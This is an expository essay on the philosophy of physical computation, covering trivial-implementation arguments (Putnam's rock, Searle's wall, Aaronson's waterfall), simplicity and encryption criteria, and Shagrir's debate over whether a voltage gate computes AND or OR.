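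But there are two ways to delete a path. Suppose the program contains this line:

```
IF colour = red THEN say "red" ELSE say "not red"
```

If we delete only the part from ELSE onwards, the robot still checks the colour, but says nothing if the square turns green. If we delete the check as well, only the instruction to say "red" remains. That robot does less than the original even when the square is red, because it no longer checks the colour. Bishop says that neighbouring robots in his series differ only in paths that neither takes. This is true if we delete only the ELSE part, but to end up with clockwork he seems to need to delete the check too. Maudlin's strips don't have this weakness, because inserting them doesn't stop anything that was moving.

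Bishop's argument also has a gap between the clockwork robot and the rock. In the robot, each state of the processor still causes the next. Bishop extends the argument to any open system because, he says, the hardware makes no difference to a computation. But Turing showed that different machines can follow the same *program*, and a machine that follows a program would also follow it on other inputs. Turing's result doesn't cover a rock that matches one trace under a mapping made for that purpose.

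### Why unused structure might still count

Chalmers objected to Bishop that the last robot isn't sensitive to its input. Bishop answered that losing this sensitivity makes no difference to a robot's experience. Suppose the original robot's camera comes loose from its frame store, the device that holds the current image, and the frame store is stuck on a red square. The robot will now report red whatever is in front of it. Bishop argued that its experience should be the same as before, because its program hasn't changed and still reads the same numbers, much as a person can hallucinate red.

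The broken camera shows that a robot can be cut off from its surroundings without losing its experience. Its program still responds to the frame store, and if the numbers there changed, its output would change too. Chalmers had already discussed a similar case in 1996, a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. Light has no effect on such a person, but stimulating their optic nerve or visual cortex would change their state in the normal way. Even if we ignore inputs, each part of the brain would have acted differently if other parts had been in different states. He thinks that real cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way. In reply to Bishop, he compared an ordinary person, a blind person and a humanoid preprogrammed to go through a single series of brain states. The first two seemed conscious to him, and the third did not.

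Chalmers also denied that his own argument about silicon chips could be turned against him. Mallah, in *The partial brain thought experiment*, quotes his reason, which is that Bishop's deletions would gradually destroy the robot's beliefs. The halfway robot would then lack the beliefs it would need to be a rational being who is badly wrong about its own experience. Chalmers answered the question of how an unused part could affect experience by saying that it is hard to see how *any* physical property does.

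Mallah, also a functionalist, objects that the changes could begin in the parts of the robot that handle vision and leave intact the parts that form beliefs about its experience. The robot would then have a false belief after all. Someone who doubts that silicon can be conscious could also use Chalmers's reply to argue that replacing neurons with chips gradually destroys beliefs. Chalmers's defence against Bishop therefore weakens his best-known argument for functionalism.

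Mallah's own answer is to remove parts of a brain and feed the remaining parts the signals they would otherwise have received. If the brain is adding 23 and 45 and the parts that handle the units are removed, the rest still works out that twenty-something plus forty-something is sixty-something, with nothing to carry. It can't detect that anything is missing. Experience in such a brain would become partial without becoming faint, and Mallah thinks a functionalist can describe Bishop's robots the same way by counting each clockwork part as missing. This gives functionalists a coherent account of the robots in the middle of the series, but it doesn't prove that clockwork parts contribute nothing to experience, which Bishop disputes.

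### Klein's dispositions

In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) states the difficulty this way: "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure." That is, a system's experience depends on what happens in it, but its computation also depends on parts that may be doing nothing. Chalmers accepts that unused structure can matter to experience. Klein instead changes the theory of implementation so that unused structure doesn't matter to the computation.

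On his theory, a system takes a computational step when it manifests a disposition to go from one state to the next. The system needs the dispositions it manifests on a given run, but not all the others in the table. It can therefore implement a program running on some inputs and not on others.

A push-button lamp with a broken connection can go on but not off. Someone presses the button once, at seven in the evening, and the lamp lights. For Chalmers, this lamp does not implement the four-entry table, because pressing the button while the lamp is on would not turn it off, as one entry requires. By Klein's standard, it did implement the table running on that evening's input. The dummy lamp with the timer still fails, because the button did not cause its light to come on at seven. So Klein can tell a working lamp from a dummy without mentioning presses that never happened. The rock in the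 morning sun also fails because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sun warms it and the rock has no disposition of its own to go from T to T+1.

On this theory, Olympia's strips and rust are irrelevant, because they affect only dispositions that the run doesn't manifest. The theory doesn't settle whether Olympia was running the program even before anyone put the strips in. The arm drains the first trough because a rod is in its way, not because the trough is full, so it seems not to be following Klara's rule at all, with or without the copies. Maudlin's position is similar. He thinks that a program might still be necessary for a mind, but that the physical activity itself would have to support the program's counterfactuals. In Klara the same gears carry out the run and support the counterfactuals, whereas in Olympia the arm carries out the run and the idle copies support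 the counterfactuals. Unlike Bishop, he doesn't think functionalism implies that experience is everywhere. His argument allows that a silicon or hydraulic brain could be conscious.

A drawback of Klein's solution is that a machine so damaged that it could respond to only one series of inputs would still count as running a mind's program on that series. Chalmers would call such a machine a wind-up toy. Klein also needs to restrict how we may group states, because a clock is disposed to pass from each of its states to the next, so with Putnam's groupings it could still match any trace.

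### Logs, films and replays

Suppose we print a log of the BASIC countdown: "N is 3, print 3; N is 2, print 2; N is 1, print 1; N is 0, stop." The program's listing determines what to do from any starting number, while the log records only what happened from 3. Nothing on the sheet changes from one value to the next. We could use Putnam's method to find a countdown in the sheet, whether printed or blank, because the sheet, like the rock, is an open system that never repeats a maximal state.

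The forum post *The conscious tape* argues that if a computation produces experience, and the same information can exist in neurons or in Tinkertoys, then a tape that holds all of that information at once should also be conscious. One commenter accepted this, provided that the tape held the computation's whole history and not just a final answer. Another replied that a trace of a program is not the program, but thought that a machine replaying the tape would reproduce the consciousness. The puzzle arises because the post treats experience as an output. It considers the alternative that experience is the computing itself, but objects that a computational analysis can't take into account how an output is produced. This objection is wrong, because Chalmers's prime-testing machine and a simpler machine perform different computations even though both always output 0.

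When a film of the countdown plays, the screen at least changes, showing 3, 2 and 1 at the right intervals. But the frame that shows 2 doesn't produce the frame that shows 1, which appears next because of its place on the reel. A closer imitation is a program that reads the log and copies each value into the processor's register in turn, so that the register itself goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. To compare these cases, suppose someone changes the 2 to a 7 before the next number appears.

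| Case | What leads to the next number | Next number after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | subtracting 1 from the present number | 6 |
| The same program, started again from 3 | subtracting 1 from the present number | 6 |
| Copying the log into the register | the next entry in the log | 1 |
| Projecting the film | the next frame on the reel | 1 |
| The printed log | nothing, since all the numbers are already there | 1 |

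Only the second case is another run of the countdown, though people might call either the second or the third a replay. The third is a run of a different program that copies lists. Chalmers and Klein would agree, since in the third case the register's 2 plays no part in producing the 1.

Even if a replay isn't a run of the computation, it might still have the experience that the original run had, if any. Computational functionalists hold that performing the right computation is enough for an experience, but something else might be enough too. To conclude that a replay feels nothing, we need a further premise, such as Maudlin's second claim or the stronger view that having an experience consists in performing a certain computation. Many functionalists hold the stronger view.

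A story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, which Maudlin discusses, shows how the two questions can have different answers. Someone scatters a brain's neurons across the universe and gives each one a cartridge that makes it fire exactly when it would have fired in the intact brain. Maudlin points out that the scattered brain no longer runs the same program, because each neuron fires regardless of what the others do. But if experience depended only on which neurons fire and when, the scattered brain would have the original experience without running the program. A film of the same neurons would not have that experience, because it contains no neurons.

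Maudlin's third claim doesn't settle the matter for films either. It applies only to systems with exactly the same activity, and light moving on a screen is not the same activity as neurons firing. A functionalist can therefore deny that a film feels anything without making experience depend on unused parts. The unused parts have to account for a difference in experience by themselves only in cases like the strips and the rusting chains, where the activity stays the same.

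## Who does the decoding, 1996 to 2026

Searle never explained how to find WordStar in his wall. Copeland (1996) gave a method in *What is computation?* to show what is wrong with it, and Scheutz (1998) retells it in *Do Walls Compute After All?* We run WordStar on a real computer for some number of steps and record what every register holds at each step. Then we pick a part of the wall to stand for each register. For the first short interval, we label each part with what its register held at the first step, and we do the same for each later interval and step. Under these labels, the wall goes through the steps of WordStar.

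Copeland found three faults in this. All the computing took place in the computer, and we copied the labels from its record afterwards. The labels cover only the time we recorded. They also don't support any claim about what the wall would have done if someone had typed a different letter. He concluded that an "honest" labelling must, at least, not be made up after the fact and must support the right counterfactuals. Chalmers and Searle had also relied on counterfactuals, but the condition about timing was Copeland's own.

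Scheutz thought he could get around both conditions. He treats whatever happens at the wall's surface during each interval as the next input, then labels the inside of the wall with the state the automaton would be in after reading the inputs so far. He argues that this rule isn't after the fact, because it covers every possible series of inputs. But although we can state the rule in advance, we can't find out which state the wall is in after fifty inputs without first running the automaton on them. Copeland's condition therefore also needs to require that we can apply the labels without running the computation ourselves.

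### Multiplying with a list of numbers

Real computers meet this tighter condition easily. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, notes that engineers design today's chips with two stable states, one near 0 volts and the other around 2 or 3 volts. They decide which voltages count as which symbol before anyone chooses a program, and the decision holds for every program. Curtis-Trudel points out that Putnam's method needs a new labelling for each automaton, one for ABA and another for ABABA. By 2026 people on internet forums were using this contrast as a test. We can describe the physical state a laptop will be in when it finishes a program even if we don't know what the program does, but we can't tell which state of Putnam's rock means "finished" unless we already know how the computation goes.

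Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, replaces the rock with something even simpler, a list of whole numbers. By Putnam's method, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can stand for the steps of any computation. For example, we can multiply 7 by 4 by starting at zero and adding 7 four times:

| Whole number | Step assigned to it |
|---|---|
| 1 | total 0, four additions left |
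| 2 | total 7, three additions left |
| 3 | total 14, two additions left |
| 4 | total 21, one addition left |
| 5 | total 28, stop |

The right-hand column contains the whole calculation, including the answer. The left-hand column only puts the rows in order, and five letters or five fence posts would do that just as well. To get 7 × 5 instead, we need a new right-hand column, and somebody has to do the multiplication to write it.

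A pocket calculator shows each digit by lighting some of seven small bars. To read it, we need a table of ten rows that matches patterns of lit bars to digits. For example, two lit bars on the right are a 1, and all seven are an 8. Another ten rows match keys to digits. If the calculator can multiply any two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, it can do 100 million different multiplications. The same twenty rows work for all of them, and none contains a product. With the list of whole numbers, we would need a different right-hand column for each of the 100 million multiplications.

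Someone could write out all those columns before anybody asked for a multiplication, and the labels would still contain every answer. Someone could also guess the column for 7 × 4 correctly. Nobody would then have multiplied anything, but the whole numbers would still contribute nothing. So Copeland's objection is better put in terms of what the mapping contains than when or how somebody made it.

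Manheim also argues that mapping whole numbers to every possible program would require solving the halting problem (telling whether any given program will ever stop), which is provably impossible. This argument adds little, because we can map the first thousand steps of a program without knowing whether it stops.

### Chess moves from a waterfall

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson turned the complaint into a question about how much work decoding takes. His example is a natural waterfall that could start in any of many physical conditions, each of which leads, by the laws of physics, to a different later condition. Suppose there are three starting conditions, and we want to match chess positions 1, 2 and 3 with moves C, A and B. We label the starting conditions "position 1", "position 2" and "position 3", and the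 conditions that follow from them "move C", "move A" and "move B", respectively. This works however the water behaves. The labeling also covers starting conditions that never occur, so we can't dismiss it for matching only one run, as we could with Putnam's rock.

But to use the waterfall to choose a move, we need what computer scientists call a reduction, which is a method for answering one kind of question by turning it into another kind that something else can answer. Suppose we have a box that can only square numbers, and we want to multiply 7 by 4. We add the numbers to get 11 and subtract them to get 3. The box squares these, giving 121 and 9. We take 9 from 121, which leaves 112, and halve that twice to get 28. The same method works for any two numbers, and the box does the hard part while we only add, subtract and halve.

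A reduction from chess to the waterfall would have to quickly turn any chess position into a starting condition for the water, and the water's final condition into a good move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any method that did this would compute the move itself and make no real use of the water. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without one and needs about as much time and memory. If he is right, we have a "perfectly observer-independent" way of saying that the waterfall has nothing to do with chess. He doesn't prove the conjecture, and says we couldn't be sure of it without knowing the physics of waterfalls in detail.

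Aaronson considers only "reasonable" ways of writing down the water's condition, which may seem to assume what he wants to show. He replies that every computational problem comes with assumptions about how we write its questions and answers. Finding the prime factors of 1591 is trivial if the number is already written as 37 × 43. Similarly, if our notation for the water's condition already included a good chess move, the problem would no longer be only about water.

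Complexity theorists had met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems that a computer can solve quickly. They wanted to call a problem hardest if every other quickly solvable problem reduces to it. But if any fast program counts as a reduction, every problem qualifies, because the program can solve the other problem directly without using the supposedly hardest one. They therefore allow only much weaker reductions, such as programs with very little memory. Aaronson concludes that calling a waterfall equivalent to chess is empty unless something too weak to solve either problem can translate between them. Our recipe for the squaring box passes this test if the translator may add, subtract and halve only a few times, because it then can't multiply by repeated addition.

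The test is less useful for very simple machines, because almost anything able to decode the push-button lamp's state could also do what the lamp does. To read the lamp's state off Chalmers's paper strip, for example, we have to check whether the number of marks is even, and the lamp does nothing more than keep track of odd and even.

### How long the mapping is

In *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, Millhouse (2019) proposes choosing the simplest acceptable interpretation of a physical system. An interpretation maps the system's physical states to states of an abstract machine, and the machine's inputs to things we could do to the system. It is acceptable only if the counterfactuals true of the machine have counterparts that are true of the system. Millhouse measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the interpretation.

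Copeland's condition about timing doesn't rule out Godfrey-Smith's bucket, which sells Coke by making ripples, because its designer assigns an output to every sequence of coins before anybody drops one in. With two kinds of coin, there are more than two million sequences of up to twenty coins. Unless the ripples follow some simple rule, the mapping needs a separate entry for each sequence. A real vending machine needs only three groups of states, however many coins people put in.

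Shortness alone isn't enough, though, because a decoder for the list of whole numbers could contain a copy of the multiplication program and run it for as many steps as the number indicates. That decoder would be only slightly longer than the program, even if the run lasted a year. Millhouse's *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018) explains that his criterion measures an interpretation's length against the complexity of the machine it describes. A decoder that includes the whole machine does badly by this measure, while the twenty rows for the calculator do well.

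The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, so an observer's choices seem to matter here too. Someone could invent a language in which Putnam's mapping is a single word. Millhouse mentions mathematicians' standard answer, that changing the language can add no more than a fixed amount to the length of the shortest program. That amount hardly matters for a mapping onto something as complicated as a mind. For a mapping onto a two-state lamp, it could exceed the rest of the program's length, so the criterion is weakest in the cases that matter least to functionalists.

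Functionalists may be more worried that implementation becomes a matter of degree. Millhouse considers setting a threshold but doesn't endorse one. If pain depends on implementing a program, functionalists would have to say either that pain fades as the mapping gets longer or that it stops at a particular length.

The criterion does better with virtual memory, which was a problem for Chalmers's requirement that each component have its own place. Joslin argued in 2006 that features like this make the mapping for an ordinary computer very complicated. Millhouse thinks Joslin overstated the complexity. The computer keeps a record of where each value is, so one short rule covers every move: check the record, then read the place it gives.

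### Whether anyone has to write the mapping down

Some commenters on Manheim's post thought he had missed the point of the examples. One, using a bag of popcorn in place of the rock, argued that a mapping doesn't act on the popcorn and needn't even be written down. If performing a computation is enough for consciousness, the commenter reasoned, it should be enough that *some* mapping would match the popcorn to the computation, since brains were conscious long before anybody tried to map them. Manheim answered that the computation takes place wherever somebody constructs the mapping, but this doesn't address the case where nobody constructs one.

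A better answer is that the brain and the popcorn differ in which mappings are possible. If computational theories of the mind are right, a fairly short mapping presumably exists from a brain to the computation it performs, although nobody has found it. Any mapping from the popcorn would have to contain the computation itself. This difference doesn't depend on whether anyone has written the mappings down, just as the length of the shortest route between two towns doesn't depend on whether anyone has drawn a map.

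Another commenter said that Manheim had ruled out some interpretations without showing how to determine in general what a system computes. Manheim accepted that "refuting" was perhaps too strong.

Curtis-Trudel doubts that we need to rule out any mappings. He treats implementation as relative to a labelling, much as speed is relative to a frame of reference. His own comparison, taken from the logician Gottlob Frege, is a pile of playing cards, which is one pack or fifty-two cards depending on what we count. Nobody concludes from this that counting is trivial. This is a good defence of computational explanation in science, because engineers and neuroscientists have reasons for choosing one labelling over another. It isn't enough for functionalists, because whether someone is in pain doesn't seem to depend on a choice of labelling. They need some mappings to count more than others regardless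 of what anyone is investigating, and shortness might provide that.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

With encryption, a short mapping can exist that hardly anyone could find. Suppose you want a stranger to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. You add a secret 518 to the 3 and a secret 227 to the 4, and hand over 521 and 231. The stranger returns 752. You subtract 745, the sum of your two secret numbers, and get 7. The stranger really did an addition but doesn't know that the answer is 7.

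Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, does this for any calculation, including a whole program. In the toy example, 752 is open to any reading. It would have meant 9, for instance, if the secret numbers had come to 743. In a full scheme, the encrypted data and the public key used to encrypt it together allow only one reading. As far as anyone knows, finding that reading without the secret key would take even a quantum computer an impossibly long time, though nobody has proved this.

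An encrypted calculation passes all the tests that the rock and the waterfall fail. The key is short, exists before anyone chooses the inputs, and works for all of them. Decrypting an answer takes no longer after a year of calculation than after a second, so the decoder can't be doing the calculation. If someone destroys the key, the processor carries on exactly as before, so it would be strange to say that it had stopped multiplying.

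In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* (2014), Aaronson takes his favourite example of this kind from his former student Andy Drucker. A computer runs an encrypted simulation of someone's brain, and the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to be shuffling random strings. Aaronson asks whether it is producing that person's consciousness.

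In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, the blogger jessicata (2025) argues that a homomorphically encrypted mind is probably conscious, if digital computers can be conscious at all. With the decryption key beside the computer, the encryption is just one more layer of software. Moving the key a centimetre further away shouldn't end an experience, nor should repeating the move until the key is a light year away. Destroying the key at that distance shouldn't end it either, because otherwise the experience would depend on a distant event that makes no difference to how the computer runs.

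Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, took the opposite view in a comment on Aaronson's post *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* (2022). In the post, Alice uploads her brain to a computer and encrypts it so that the simulated Alice can read some encrypted emails. Kosoy argued that the computer isn't running Alice at all unless Alice knows the decryption key. By Kosoy's definition, the universe runs a program only if physical history would have been different had the program given different outputs, and we have to judge this by what Alice knows about physics and mathematics. Since Alice can't predict how her behaviour would show up in the encrypted data, her behaviour and the data count as unconnected. Whether a computer runs a program then depends on someone's knowledge, which is close to Searle's conclusion, though the reasoning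 is quite different. An odd result is that two identical computers might differ in what they run because one Alice had memorised a key before uploading and the other hadn't, even if the key never came up again.

According to jessicata, someone who knew the complete physical state of the computer running the encrypted mind couldn't work out in any practical time what the mind was thinking, although the mind itself would know. From this, jessicata infers that there may be more to reality than physics, either more information or more computing power. One commenter objected that the same reasoning would apply to a rainbow, whose appearance depends entirely on light and droplets even if nobody could calculate it efficiently from a list of particles. The reply was that the rainbow may not be hard to calculate in the same sense, and that if it is, it raises the same puzzle.

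The commenter has the stronger argument. A very large number has definite prime factors even if no one ever finds them, and the difficulty of finding them is no evidence that anything besides the number determines them. Similarly, the difficulty of breaking a code limits what outsiders can learn about an encrypted program, but doesn't change what the machine is doing. The waterfall is different, because if Aaronson's conjecture is true, even someone who knew every possible mapping would find none that made the water useful for chess.

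## One device, two computations, 2001 to 2025

The tests that exclude rocks and waterfalls don't always determine which function a circuit computes. A well-made circuit can pass all of them under two mappings that assign it different functions, even when both mappings are short, hold for every input and exist before anyone switches the circuit on.

The usual examples are logic gates, the small circuits from which engineers build processors. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

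### Swapping the labels

Take a gate that works with two voltages, high and low. Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high means 1, this is an AND gate, and if high means 0, it is an OR gate. Engineers use both conventions and call them positive and negative logic. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir credits the example to Ned Block (1995) and Mark Sprevak (2010).

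The AND and OR readings of the gate may differ only in name. Both group the voltages in the same way, and exchanging 0 and 1 throughout turns the table for AND into the table for OR. On this view, the gate follows a single pattern, in which the output is in a certain state only when both inputs are in that state.

### Moving the line between 0 and 1

Shagrir had published a more troublesome example in 2001, in which a higher voltage always means 1. In the version in Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), a device distinguishes three ranges: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). It outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows cover all nine combinations.

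| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Every row fits AND if only high counts as 1, and OR if medium also counts as 1. When the device receives 5 volts on each input and puts out 5 volts, it goes from two 0s to a 0 under the first grouping and from two 1s to a 1 under the second.

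Unlike Putnam's groupings, each of these is an unbroken band of voltages, so its members resemble one another, as Godfrey-Smith required. The device also supports the counterfactuals, since it would follow either table whatever inputs it received. And one can tell what a voltage stands for without running the computation.

This case is harder to dismiss than the label swap because it involves more than a choice of names. Even if we agree that high means 1, we still have to decide whether 5 volts belongs with 1 volt or with 9.

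Shagrir has another device that answers an objection to this one. AND and OR are mirror images, so an opponent could say that the device follows the same pattern under both groupings, with only the dividing line in a different place. The other device outputs high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, it computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. If medium counts as 1 too, it computes OR. No change of labels turns XOR into OR, because XOR gives 1 for two of the four input combinations and OR gives 1 for three.

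The physics still limits which pairs of functions one gate can compute under different groupings. In an earlier paper, *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir described a three-range gate that was supposed to compute XOR under one grouping and NAND under the other. (NAND gives 0 only when both inputs are 1.) No gate can do this if the line between 0 and 1 moves as before. Suppose one input is high and the other medium. For XOR they count as 1 and 0, so the output must be high. For NAND they both count as 1, so the output must be low. The 2022 book pairs XOR with OR instead, which works.

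The ambiguity also arises in larger circuits, such as one that sends the same two inputs to Shagrir's AND/OR device and his XOR/OR device. If only high counts as 1, the pair adds two binary digits, with the XOR giving the units and the AND giving the carry. Two high inputs then produce a high carry and a medium unit, which is 10, or two in binary. If medium also counts as 1, the same output voltages are 1 and 1, and both devices are OR gates.

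Shagrir argues that we could build circuits of any size this way, each implementing two different automata with the same number of gates. He reports that Fresco, Copeland and Wolf proved in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021) that once a function involves five or more such gates, there is almost no chance that the differences cancel out and leave two descriptions of the same overall function.

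### The argument from content

Shagrir accepts that the three-range device implements both AND and OR, and that this is a physical fact with nothing to do with meaning. He thinks computing requires something further:

1. A physical system may implement several automata at once.
2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we may count one of these automata in one setting and another in a different setting.
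3. So something must determine which automaton counts.
4. At least part of what determines it is the content of the system's states, that is, what they represent.

He concludes that what a system computes depends partly on content. This is the semantic view of computation.

He supports step 2 with an example of two people who use machines to add. One has the pair of three-range devices, and the other has an ordinary adder that can't also work as two OR gates. We would say that the machines perform the same computation. If the first person then used hers for a task that needed two OR gates, we would stop saying so, although nothing inside it had changed.

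For step 4, suppose a three-range device works as a sensor. If its low and medium outputs represent apples and its high outputs represent oranges, Shagrir says it computes AND. If we move it to surroundings where medium outputs represent oranges, it computes OR. The computation depends only on which states share a content. It would be the same if the outputs represented green and red things instead, divided at the same point.

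This settles the question only because two of the three ranges happen to have the same content. Suppose low stands for apples, medium for mandarins and high for oranges. We can group mandarins with oranges, as citrus fruit, or with apples, as fruit that aren't oranges, so content no longer settles which grouping to use. Shagrir could answer that three contents require a function with three values. But then his opponents can ask why three voltage ranges didn't already require one.

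The argument also doesn't cover devices whose internal states represent nothing. Shagrir (2018) discusses such cases in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* and says that what the system computes is "truly" indeterminate.

### Keeping all three ranges

Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo both reject step 2 in their 2018 replies to this argument. They think a device has a more basic computational structure, which we can describe without choosing between AND and OR.

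Dewhurst identifies the device's computation by its full table of voltages. Coelho Mollo saw that this would prevent a device with different voltages from performing the same computation, so he keeps only the pattern of inputs and outputs. If we call the voltage ranges A, B and C, two A inputs give A, two C inputs give C, and every other combination gives B. A device made of water pipes could follow the same pattern. Both philosophers accept that calling the device an AND gate may depend on what its states represent, but they deny that calling it an AND gate is part of saying what it computes.

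On this view, physics determines which computation a device performs, but Shagrir thinks the consequences are unacceptable. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all do their job by computing AND, and someone discovers that a few of them distinguish three voltage ranges and the rest only two. Coelho Mollo has to say that the two kinds of sensor never performed the same computation. He accepts this and says it is "as it should be", because the three-range sensors can do more. Dewhurst worries that if we keep looking for differences, we will find that no two machines compute the same thing. He suggests that experts can pick out the properties relevant to what they want to explain. Shagrir replies that this helps only if a device has several computational properties to pick from, and Dewhurst's account allows it only one.

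We can avoid this consequence without bringing in content if the three-range device has the A, B and C structure and, because of it, the AND and OR structures too. It would then share one computation with the ordinary sensors but not the others, much as a metal bar and a wooden bar can have the same temperature but differ in other ways. Shagrir accepts the comparison with temperature for *implementing* an automaton but rejects it for *computing*, since we may classify a device by only one of the automata it implements. This seems to be a point about how people classify devices, and it leaves open whether the device performs all of the computations.

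### Following the wires to the arm

Piccinini accepts that something outside the device determines which automaton counts, but he denies that it has to be content. On his mechanistic account, we should look at what the device is connected to, such as a keyboard and a display, or sense organs and muscles. If the output goes to a mechanical arm that moves at high voltage and stays still at medium or low voltage, the device works as an AND gate in that system, and we don't need to ask what the voltages represent.

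Shagrir answers by changing how the arm behaves. Suppose a medium voltage makes it move a little and a high voltage makes it move a lot. We can then group the small movement with either the large one or no movement, so we again have to choose between OR and AND. Considering more of the surroundings may not help, because the large movement might reach all the apples and the small movement only the small apples. Shagrir claims only that nobody has shown that facts about the surroundings always settle the matter, not that they never could.

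Shagrir also describes a case in which content and wiring support different computations. Medium and high outputs both represent oranges, but only a high output moves the arm. We need OR to explain how the system sorts fruit and AND to explain when the arm moves. He thinks content should determine which computation the system performs, because scientists use computations to explain tasks such as finding the edges in an image, which they describe in terms of what the system represents. But the device can use the same voltages to sort fruit by computing OR and to move the arm by computing AND, so we don't have to choose between the two.

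### Egan on mathematical content

The philosopher Frances Egan agrees with Shagrir that theories in cognitive science specify which mathematical function a system computes. In her view, such a theory groups physical states, such as patterns of firing neurons, and maps the groups onto the numbers or truth values of a function. If a system adds, some of its states correspond to the numbers being added and others to their sums. We can then say that those states represent numbers. Egan calls this mathematical content, and in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* she describes it as "a trivial consequence" of specifying which function the system computes.

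Egan treats content about the world, such as edges or food, differently. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she calls such content a "gloss", an informal characterisation that suits some purpose. In the discussion below the summary, she gives the example of a frog that snaps at flies. A theorist may say that a state of the frog's brain means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether the aim is to explain the frog's ecological niche, its survival or the workings of the mechanism. If computation depended on such content, it would be partly a gloss too, and Egan wants computational structures to be real.

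That is why the gates matter to her. In a symposium on the book in January 2026, Shagrir applied the label swap to a robot arm. His gate is the mirror image of the two-voltage gate described above, so its output is low only when both inputs are low. Sensors on the left and right of the arm's gripping surface supply the inputs.

| How the arm is set up | When the arm moves | Function that explains it |
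|---|---|---|
| pressure sends a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm | when something presses on either side | OR |
| pressure sends a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm | only when something presses on both sides | AND |

The gate is the same in both arms. Shagrir says it is an OR gate in one and an AND gate in the other because of what its voltages represent.

Egan answered in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the two arms differ in their causes, not in their meanings. The gate's own organisation determines how it reacts to a given voltage, and the sensors causally determine which voltages reach it. She sees no indeterminacy left for content to resolve once we specify the gate's behaviour at every voltage.

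Egan is right about the arm. An engineer with a wiring diagram could predict every movement without knowing that anything represents pressure. But this doesn't make the gate by itself an AND gate or an OR gate. If the wiring helps to determine the function, what the gate computes depends on things outside it. If the full table of voltages is all there is to the computation, "AND" and "OR" look like glosses, as "fly" and "food" are. Shagrir had warned that Egan's mathematical content might end up as a gloss. She may not mind much, since she thinks there is little point in asking whether neurons *really* represent particular mathematical objects. But in that case we learn less about the brain than we seem to from a theory that it computes integration.

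In a brain, researchers also have to find the groupings before they can argue about them. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue against Egan that finding them already depends on content. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan reads them as saying that experimenters look for neural signals that vary with what they take to be the content, such as a feature of a stimulus. She agrees that experimenters have to look for such a variable. It doesn't follow that the grouping depends on the variable, any more than a buried pipe depends on the metal detector used to find it.

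### Both, one or neither

Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in a short book also called *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, say that computation is indeterminate when a system could be computing any of several functions and there is "no fact of the matter" about which one it is computing. Fresco and colleagues hold that, except in special cases, a physical system's behavior doesn't determine what function it computes. They warn that neuroscientists who find a function that fits a group of neurons should be careful about announcing that the neurons compute it, because the same neurons may serve several purposes through different computations.

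In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir add that people have been using one name for two phenomena. One concerns how we group a system's physical states and match them to abstract ones, as with the three voltage ranges. The other, the label swap, arises even when everyone agrees on the grouping, so solving one problem may not solve the other.

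Curtis-Trudel treats implementation as relative to a labelling, and applied this idea to the problem in 2022. The three-range device computes AND but not OR if we count only high as 1, and OR but not AND if we count medium as 1 too. The relevant labelling depends on what we are trying to explain, and given that labelling there is one right answer about what the device computes.

People draw three different conclusions from all this, and they bear very differently on whether computation depends on an observer.

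One answer is that the device performs both computations. Chalmers can say this because he allows a system to perform several at once. The device satisfies both truth tables whether or not anyone is interested in either, so only the choice of which computation to talk about is observer-relative. Curtis-Trudel's view comes close to this, since AND and OR are each the right answer under one labelling. Functionalists face a further problem, because a large enough circuit of such gates might have two minds, a possibility Shagrir has used against them.

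Another view is that the device performs one computation, which people describe in two ways. This is a natural view of the label swap. For the three-range device, it means following Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo in taking the structure with A, B and C as the computation. That computation is the same whether the describer calls it "AND" or "OR".

The third view is that the device computes neither function until someone uses it for one of them. Of the three, only this view makes computation observer-relative, and Searle and Preston would probably accept it. The physics doesn't determine whether the device computes AND or OR, so an agent has to choose.

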